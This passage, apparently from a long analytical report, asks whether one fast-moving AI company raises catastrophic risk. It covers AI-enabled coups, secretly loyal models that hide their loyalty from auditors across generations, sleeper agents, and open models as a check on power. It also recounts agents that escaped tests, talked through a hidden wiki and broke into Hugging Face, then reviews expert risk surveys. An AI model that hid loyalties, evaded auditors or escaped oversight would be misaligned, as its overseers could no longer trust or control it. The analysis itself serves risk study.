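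These precedents apply less well to a company than they seem to. Such small forces succeed only if other troops do not intervene, and soldiers who would stand aside for a colonel might not do so for a software executive. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies. The premise is more convincing for a president or general, who already has lawful command and needs only to remove the people who might refuse an order.

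#### Secret loyalties

If a chief executive replaced most of his company's researchers with AI that obeyed him, he could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would do the same to their successors, until one of them ended up in a ministry or an army. Such a model would behave normally while looking for ways to serve the executive, which is more ambitious than a backdoor that changes a model's behaviour only for a few rare inputs.

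But someone might well discover a secret loyalty. With today's methods, building one into a prominent model would take a great deal of technical work, and anyone involved could reveal it. Buyers could test the model on huge numbers of cases, study its internal workings and ask to see its training data. The loyalty would also have to escape detection repeatedly. If auditors had an independent 20% chance of finding it in each generation, it would go undetected through five generations only about 33% of the time.

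The reply is that the human researchers may be gone by then, and the company's AI may be much better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI is at finding it. The company might also refuse to share its training data, citing security or trade secrecy. And once one generation of AI is loyal, it can help hide the loyalty of the next, so the auditors' chances of detecting it in each generation would not be independent. These replies are strongest if one company is far ahead. While several developers have models of similar strength, a government can use one company's model to examine another's.

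#### Exclusive access

Frontier models are becoming more expensive to train, so fewer companies may be able to afford them. Within a company, executives could restrict its strongest models for security reasons while keeping their own access. An intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. In that case, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead of its rival as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, an early model that wrote barely coherent text.

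However far ahead it is, the company depends on things it does not control, including chips from other firms' factories, electricity and courts that enforce its contracts. Its government can regulate it, break it up or seize it, and can send police to its data centres even if the company has better AI. For now, these constraints seem to rule out a takeover by a company acting alone.

The government's power over the company may not stay decisive, because the government has to recognise the danger in time. American competition cases often take years, and US law allows a monopoly unless the company behaves anti-competitively. Forethought illustrates the problem by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Seizing the company also carries a risk, because the officials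 who gained control of its AI could abuse it too. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the head of a government AI project takes over the country.

A company could, in theory, grow richer than everybody else. Hadshar points out that no company now earns 1% of the world's output. If a company started at 0.1% and doubled every year while the rest of the world didn't grow, it would need ten years to match the rest of the world combined, so governments would have plenty of time to notice.

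Gradual dependence on a company is harder for a state to counter. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the company Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a government council that controls American AI. It also supplies the council's advisers, data analysis and security systems, and thousands of their small recommendations favour the company. No single event gives the state a clear reason to send in the police.

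#### How much evidence there is

This case rests mostly on reasoning and on analogy with past coups, which happened without AI and mostly in fragile states. Secret loyalties have some experimental evidence, since researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But in early 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

Stix and colleagues mention a crude example from an actual product. Elon Musk's AI company reportedly instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and one of its engineers seemed to confirm this. The instruction was in plain words and outsiders found it, so it was not a well-hidden loyalty. But the case suggests that a company can bias a widely used model in its owner's favour.

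A coup in one country would not by itself be a global catastrophe. Davidson and colleagues argue that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI might then dominate other countries, and could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Hadshar accepts that the path from taking over one institution to controlling the world might be long. A single company's speed matters most for the step from national to global control, because a takeover of one country could spread further if no other country had comparable AI.

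### Open models as a check on power

On 23 September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that AI might concentrate power unjustly as well as escape human control. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. He added that a company or country that trusts only itself with AI can use that belief to justify almost anything. This counts against the common claim that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones, although his statement did not commit OpenAI to anything.

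Yann LeCun thinks open models are the remedy for concentrated power. In a June speech at the UN, summarised in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026), he warned that if a few American and Chinese companies build everybody's AI assistants, those companies could end up shaping opinion, culture and language everywhere. Most countries cannot afford to build large models alone, so LeCun advises Project Tapestry, in which each country keeps its cultural material private and contributes only numerical parameters to a shared open model. Derek Levine argues similarly in Asia Times that concentrated control of information is a more serious danger than loss of control over AI. He wants competition and transparency, not slower development.

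The case against open models is that their developers cannot recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei told the Security Council AI could help terrorists create biological weapons. He was not speaking about open models in particular, but an open model would make this danger hardest to contain.

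LeCun considers such fears overstated. He says that having a recipe is not the same as building a weapon, that defensive uses of AI tend to keep pace with attacks, and that banning open models would be as misguided as trying to limit the printing press. The laboratory trial supports his point about recipes, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. His claim about defence is weaker, because some defenders, such as hospitals and vaccine makers, cannot move quickly. He also spoke before the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement of its first "Critical" model.

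The attack did not change the view of Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. He told the Security Council that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems, while defenders everywhere are more likely to rely on open tools they can afford (Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026)). He has an interest in this argument because his company distributes open models, but the attack did come from a company's unreleased model.

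Open models could weaken a company's hold over what people read, because an assistant does not have to be the best in the world to give an independent answer. They would do less to stop a company from keeping the strongest AI to itself. A company with a thousand times as many chips as its critics can run a thousand times as many copies of the same open model, and it may have a better one that it has not released.

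Costs also favour the leader. Davidson and colleagues cited estimates that each year the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 2.5, while the computing power needed for a given performance falls to a third. At those rates, somebody could match this year's $900 million frontier model for about $100 million in two years, but a new frontier model would by then cost about $5.6 billion. Open developers could therefore copy old capabilities cheaply and still fall behind. Falling costs also limit what secrecy can achieve, because others could afford dangerous capabilities within a few years even if no company released its models.

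Some proposals would share the strongest models without letting everybody download them. Davidson and colleagues want companies to give several independent parties access, and militaries to buy AI from more than one supplier. Forethought suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow agreed rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His plan would prevent one company from having the only powerful AI, but somebody would have to decide who was following the rules. American leadership would keep much of that power in the country where most of the leading companies are based. A country that lost access would have little recourse unless it had its own models.

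## The objection that capability turns into harm slowly

A company's progress can cause a global catastrophe only if it has large effects outside the company. Many critics expect those effects to take decades, as they did with earlier inventions, and expect people to use the time to correct mistakes.

The best-known version of this objection is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count even electricity as a "normal" technology, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan suggests that AI may transform society on a similar scale. They also don't expect AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that anyone who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing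 might have misunderstood their argument.

### Why effects might lag behind abilities

Their case against a sudden catastrophe has four steps:

1. New methods can appear quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work.
2. An AI system's power depends on what it can reach and change in the world, not on its test scores.
3. Organisations give a system access to important things only after it has proved reliable with less important ones.
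4. Dangerous faults therefore appear while they can do little damage, and ordinary safeguards have time to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come mainly from its use, so how fast its methods improve is "not directly relevant" to its effects. If they are right, premise 5, that one company's speed makes global harm more likely, is doubtful.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, economists could find little gain in productivity. Factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and train people to work in new ways. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Like the program AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, they improved through repeated practice. But they took more than two decades, because engineers could safely make each round of road tests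 only a little more ambitious than the last.

Test scores are weak evidence about these later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law. The tasks that would change the legal profession most if AI could do them, such as preparing a court filing, have no single correct answer and are much harder to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, so they concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power. They propose ordinary engineering safeguards: limiting a system's access to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down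 and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

Companies also have some incentive to be careful. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies faced weaker pressure, because a social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car.

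### How reliability changes the time horizon

METR finds a time horizon by giving a model tasks of many different lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. For Claude Opus 4.5, with its horizons of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, the odds of success rise by about half each time the task halves in length:

odds of success on a task of t minutes = 1.5^(log₂(289/t))

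The curve reaches a 95% success rate, or odds of 19 to 1, at just under two minutes. The two-minute figure is very rough, but it illustrates why a bank might not trust the model with its payments.

The delay may be short, though. AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length of task that models complete with 80% success would grow from 27 to 289 minutes in a little over 14 months. Reaching 95% success on 289-minute tasks would take about two and a half years, if the curve relating success rate to task length kept its shape.

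METR's tests can no longer reliably measure the horizons of the newest models, so they can't show whether the trend is continuing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Models reached this limit by improving, so it does not suggest that progress has stopped.

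### Code, releases and earnings

Economic data support the view that useful results lag behind technical ability. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Perhaps the extra code had to wait for people to review it, or added features that few users wanted.

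McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Companies that have only just adopted agents may need more time to profit from them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Research has a similar gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor sum up such evidence in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, by saying agents "can't yet do" open-ended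 AI research.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden transformation of the economy but weaker evidence about danger, because harm doesn't have to go through the same stages as economic change. A malicious program can do damage without winning customers or raising anyone's earnings.

### What LeCun and Marcus got right

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus raise the more basic objection that current methods may never produce the abilities on which the most serious warnings depend. LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks they learn too little about how the physical world works. Marcus has long argued that these models reason unreliably and make things up, especially in situations unlike their training data.

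One of LeCun's specific predictions failed quickly. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer such questions. His broader prediction still stands, since researchers do not agree that any language model has reached human-level intelligence. But it has become harder to test, because developers now train their models on images and practice tasks as well as text.

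Marcus's predictions have held up better. In December 2022, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would solve many items from older tests but still invent facts fluently and stumble on complicated problems. He also predicted that other programs would not be able to rely on its output, a claim that is now largely out of date because coding agents routinely pass instructions to other programs. His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) looks worse, because METR's 50% horizon has since grown from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Marcus could fairly reply that newer systems combine deep learning with conventional software tools, as he had recommended.

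Both men were more accurate when they predicted that models would remain unreliable than when they named things models could not do. Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, a system may not need it to be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have it.

### How forecasts about benchmarks have fared

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon models would pass a test. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that progress had beaten the forecasts on three of them but fallen short on the fourth, which measures whether a model can still recognise an image altered to fool it. That exception supports the sceptics' point about reliability.

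Some of the clearest forecasting failures have been in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao commented on the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

| Test | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | In 2021, forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 | Best score of about 50% by June 2022 |
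| International Mathematical Olympiad | In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath | In November 2024, Tao expected the problems to resist AI for several years | In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a harder tier that Epoch added in 2025 |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on that harder tier was only about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle-like environments, have risen even faster. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score was 0.5% in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's standard conditions.

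The cases in the table are not a random sample, because people remember spectacular mistakes. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. A sceptic's argument is therefore weak if it relies on models continuing to fail a particular test.

Enthusiasts also have a poor record when they predict physical or economic change. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion, recalls that in 2017 somebody now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and told him that robots would be building skyscrapers there within 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would lead us to expect this contrast between tests and the physical world.

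Early evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions is mixed. In 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This does not strictly refute the prediction, because many people give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier experiment. But it counts against their broader view that skilled people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

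### Their replies to the events of 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies to jobs and growth. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

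Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about the contest between attackers and defenders because defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, but defenders came to use them too, and knew their own systems better than attackers did. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition. They write that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that keeping a capability from spreading may give defenders only a few more months. They want governments to use that time to strengthen defences, for example by paying for AI-assisted security tests and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

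This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's original conclusion more conditional. Safeguards may have time to work, but only if somebody builds them, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think the American government is bad at this sort of work. Slower AI progress would give a slow government more time to prepare, so speed matters more in this version of the argument than in the 2025 version.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) turned to the agents that had escaped from tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* takes a middle position between security specialists and AI safety researchers, most of whom see the incidents as a crisis of alignment. It mentions that OpenAI's agents had also used an old wiki to communicate and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

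Other critics treat the Hugging Face attack as a failure of ordinary safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers called it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's use of "civilizations" and "conspiracy" to describe the agents in a popular account, because she thinks such language distracts from OpenAI's failure to act on warnings. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), Marcus makes a similar complaint and cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who nonetheless wants companies to isolate and test their agents much better. These critics are right that the attack can be explained without attributing feelings to the agents, but it is still dangerous if companies fail to stop attacks that ordinary safeguards could prevent.

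Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in 2025 that making models useless for security work would hurt defenders, while determined attackers would find other tools. Hugging Face's defence supports this claim. AI helped the company detect and reconstruct the intrusion, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but the safeguards on leading models blocked its requests to analyse the attack. The company turned instead to GLM, a Chinese model that Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, describes as a way round American restrictions.

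### A slow case and a fast case

The objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends a year training a model and another year turning it into a system that sets drug doses in hospitals. The system has a hidden fault that kills one patient in 10,000. It treats 50,000 patients in its first year, and the number doubles every year. The fault kills five people in the first year, ten in the second and 20 in the third. Total deaths pass 1,000 about seven and a half years after the first hospital installs the system.

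The Hugging Face attack is an example of capability turning into harm quickly, since OpenAI discovered it only 12 days after the agents had rebuilt their message board. Suppose training the model had also taken a year.

| Step | Dosing system | Attacking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 12 months | 12 months |
| Building a product | 12 months | Not needed |
| Getting access | Each hospital has to agree | Agents use flaws, stolen credentials and existing connections |
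| Spreading | Patients double every year | About 700 agents join within days |
| Time in which people could notice and respond | About seven and a half years | 12 days |
| Total | About nine and a half years | Just over a year |
| Total if the company trains the model twice as fast | About nine years | Just over six months |

Doubling the company's pace shortens the time until the hospital deaths by about 5%, so Narayanan and Kapoor are nearly right that pace doesn't matter in that case. But it shortens the time until the attack by almost half. AI might also help the company build the dosing system sooner, though hospitals would still have to wait to see how patients fared.

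Unreliability also protects people less in the fast case. A hospital needs the system to work nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

In practice, failed attempts can alert defenders, and the attempts would not be fully independent, because a repaired flaw would stop them all.

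Some threats fit neither of the two cases. A group trying to start a pandemic would not need anyone else to adopt its technology, but it would still have to learn laboratory skills and obtain materials. A company that gained power as governments came to depend on its models would need wide adoption, and voters and rivals would have years to notice. The physical obstacles that slow useful products would also slow an attacker trying to turn a quick break-in into mass deaths.

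Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that systems earn access gradually looks like the weakest step in their argument when applied to a fast-moving company. An AI company is the first large user of the internal models it develops, so it can connect them to important systems without convincing anyone outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, little more than a year earlier.

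The ordinary safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would still help inside a company. OpenAI had about six weeks to use them between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the attack.

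## What expert estimates of the danger are worth

Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe has to guess, among other things, how long people would have to respond. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed this estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner. Hubinger later added that the risk from current models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

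### What a percentage means

A stated probability expresses how confident somebody is. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. We can't check Hubinger's figure this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to compare the estimate with the outcome.

A probability of catastrophe also means little unless we know which event it covers, by when, and under what conditions. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) notes that he has also given a range of 10% to 50%, but without a deadline,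 so the two answers need not conflict. It also quotes Paul Christiano's "50/50 chance of doom", which applies to the period shortly after AI reaches human level. Someone who accepts that figure but thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching human level this century would put the overall risk at 30%, plus whatever risk comes from weaker systems.

Even a complete estimate does not show how much one company's speed matters. Imagine two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks it would fall to 4% if the fastest company slowed to an ordinary pace. The other thinks it would stay at 10%, because a rival would build the same systems a few months later. Only the first accepts premise 5, that the company's speed makes global harm more likely, but both would give the same answer in a survey that asked only for the chance of catastrophe. The survey would need a second question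 about the chance if the company slowed down, so that one answer could be subtracted from the other.

None of the large surveys does this, though some come close. The 272 experts who gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, even with precautions, also gave estimates for other dangers. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 18% for concentration of power and 16.6% for an AI arms race. The last figure concerns competition among developers, but we can't add it to the others because one disaster could involve all three. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* asked how concentrated frontier AI will be in 2035. 46% of respondents expected a few actors to control it and 54% expected it to spread to dozens, but the question didn't cover how dangerous it will be.

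### The AI Impacts survey

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

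In its main question, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents one of two other versions. One was about people's inability to control AI, and the other set a limit of 100 years. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

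People often quote this result as if it covered only extinction. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, told TVW that the median view was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The question also covered disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how respondents divided their answers between the two. Some respondents had written about outcomes other than extinction, so the median for extinction alone is probably lower.

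The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least 10% in 2023.

#### How much the wording matters

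The same researchers gave inconsistent answers about dates. They said machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that it would not be possible to automate every occupation until 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a 56-year gap makes little sense, and AI Impacts does not know why it is so large.

Probabilities of extinction may be just as sensitive. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to an ordinary request for a percentage. AI Impacts replies that this has happened in only one study, and that somebody who means 0.0001% but wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the answers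 in Karger's study changed so much. The exact percentages deserve little trust until somebody repeats the experiment with AI researchers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by a University College London team that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers tell "a very different story", in which the existential threat was not a leading concern. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. An open question shows which dangers researchers think of first,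 but not how likely they consider the ones they don't mention.

#### Who answered

Only about 10% of those invited took part in AI Impacts' latest survey. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the previous survey. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by not mentioning risk in its invitations and by paying people to answer. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. So committed worriers did not produce the result, but many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject.

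A rough calculation shows how much non-response could matter. Suppose that researchers who would give at least 10% were k times as likely to answer as the rest. If they make up 51% of respondents, their share of everyone invited is

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49k)

That share is 34% if k is 2 and 26% if k is 3. Even with a very lopsided response, about a quarter of the field would still give at least 10%, although the median would be well below 10%. The UCL survey had an even lower response rate, 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison.

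Self-selected samples can give quite different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who came to an event at Harvard. Their median estimate before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The researchers who ran the Harvard survey think self-selection explains much of the gap, along with small changes to the question and the passage of time.

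AI Impacts' survey probably underrepresents people at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to survey. This may bias the results, since people at these companies know more about unreleased models than academics do, but nobody knows whether they would have given higher or lower answers.

#### Answers from before 2025

The respondents in December 2024 could not have known about the break-in at Hugging Face or OpenAI's first "Critical" model. Alexander expects that estimates would be higher now, which seems plausible, but the little evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly support it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. A little over 40% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, compared with 51% in AI Impacts' survey. But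 the two surveys covered different events, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the poll can't show that estimates have fallen either.

Its question on pace is more useful here. Nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. These views are about the whole industry, but they show that many researchers who have not settled on a high probability of disaster would still prefer to go slower.

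### Specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know about AI, which does not make them good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated various dangers, exchanged arguments over several months and revised their answers. On AI, the two groups remained far apart:

| Event by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
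|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 12% | 2.13% |

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. Specialists may see a danger that generalists miss, or people who already feared AI may have been more likely to become specialists in its risks. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the specialists had given this only an 8.6% chance of happening by then, not much higher than the superforecasters' estimate. This error counts against low estimates of the danger that assume slow progress, but less against those of superforecasters who expect powerful AI and think people will keep it under control.

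The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, called LEAP, every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median specialist expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The participants differ from those of 2022, so comparing the results does not show whether individuals changed their minds. But because the two groups' dates are so close, any large gap that remains between their estimates of danger probably comes from what they expect to happen after such systems arrive.

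In late spring, the Institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In an article relayed by Insider.gr, Bloomberg calls the Institute's surveys the best attempt it knows of to forecast AI. It says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone and that its best guess is "probably not", but it still finds the odds worrying.

These panels have wording problems too. One LEAP question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who thinks the scenario impossible should still answer 23% if they are sure that 23 of every 100 colleagues will choose "rapid". The Institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

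### What METR's report can change in a forecast

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, which gives forecasters a reason to bring their dates forward. How far forward depends on how much progress is still needed, which METR did not measure. If a forecaster had thought fully automated AI research was six years away at the old pace, it would take a little over three years at 1.9 times that pace. It would take more than four years at 1.4 times, METR's figure when it includes other developers' models, and about five and a half at 1.1 times, the lowest of its results. All of these times would be shorter if the pace kept rising.

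Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a doubled pace goes beyond what METR measured. Forecasts of nearly complete automation by the end of 2027, which extrapolate Anthropic's own index, go further still. Showing that faster research would lead to catastrophe requires different evidence. Alexander recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, had put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80% before METR published its report. The report might reasonably change his timeline, but it contains nothing about whether AI able to do research would turn against people. It therefore supports a higher figure only to the extent that faster progress leaves less time for safety work.

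### The case against quoting a number

Individual estimates cover almost the whole possible range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In AI Impacts' survey, the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%. Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". He is right that the median is not a consensus. When estimates differ this much, most of them must be badly wrong, and averaging them does not show which ones.

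One reason for the disagreement is that no comparable event exists. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Heidy Khlaaf complains that nobody can test the scenarios. She argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. That is a good objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but it applies less well to the separate steps of a scenario. Researchers can test many of those steps, such as whether agents resist shutdown or whether AI helps people in a laboratory.

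To give a single figure for the chance of extinction by synthetic plague, a forecaster also has to combine many guesses that the figure doesn't show. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. The temperature, the order and the environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing, so the forecaster has to guess about each.

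The Breakthrough Journal essay makes this criticism at greater length. It draws on years of work examining environmental predictions of disaster, and calls for checking the pathways and mathematics behind any risk estimate that looks precise. One example is a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce greenhouse gases potent enough to make the planet uninhabitable. The essay asks why an AI able to commandeer that much industry could not make more warheads. This is a fair question, and it shows how much a result can depend on what the analyst chooses to hold fixed.

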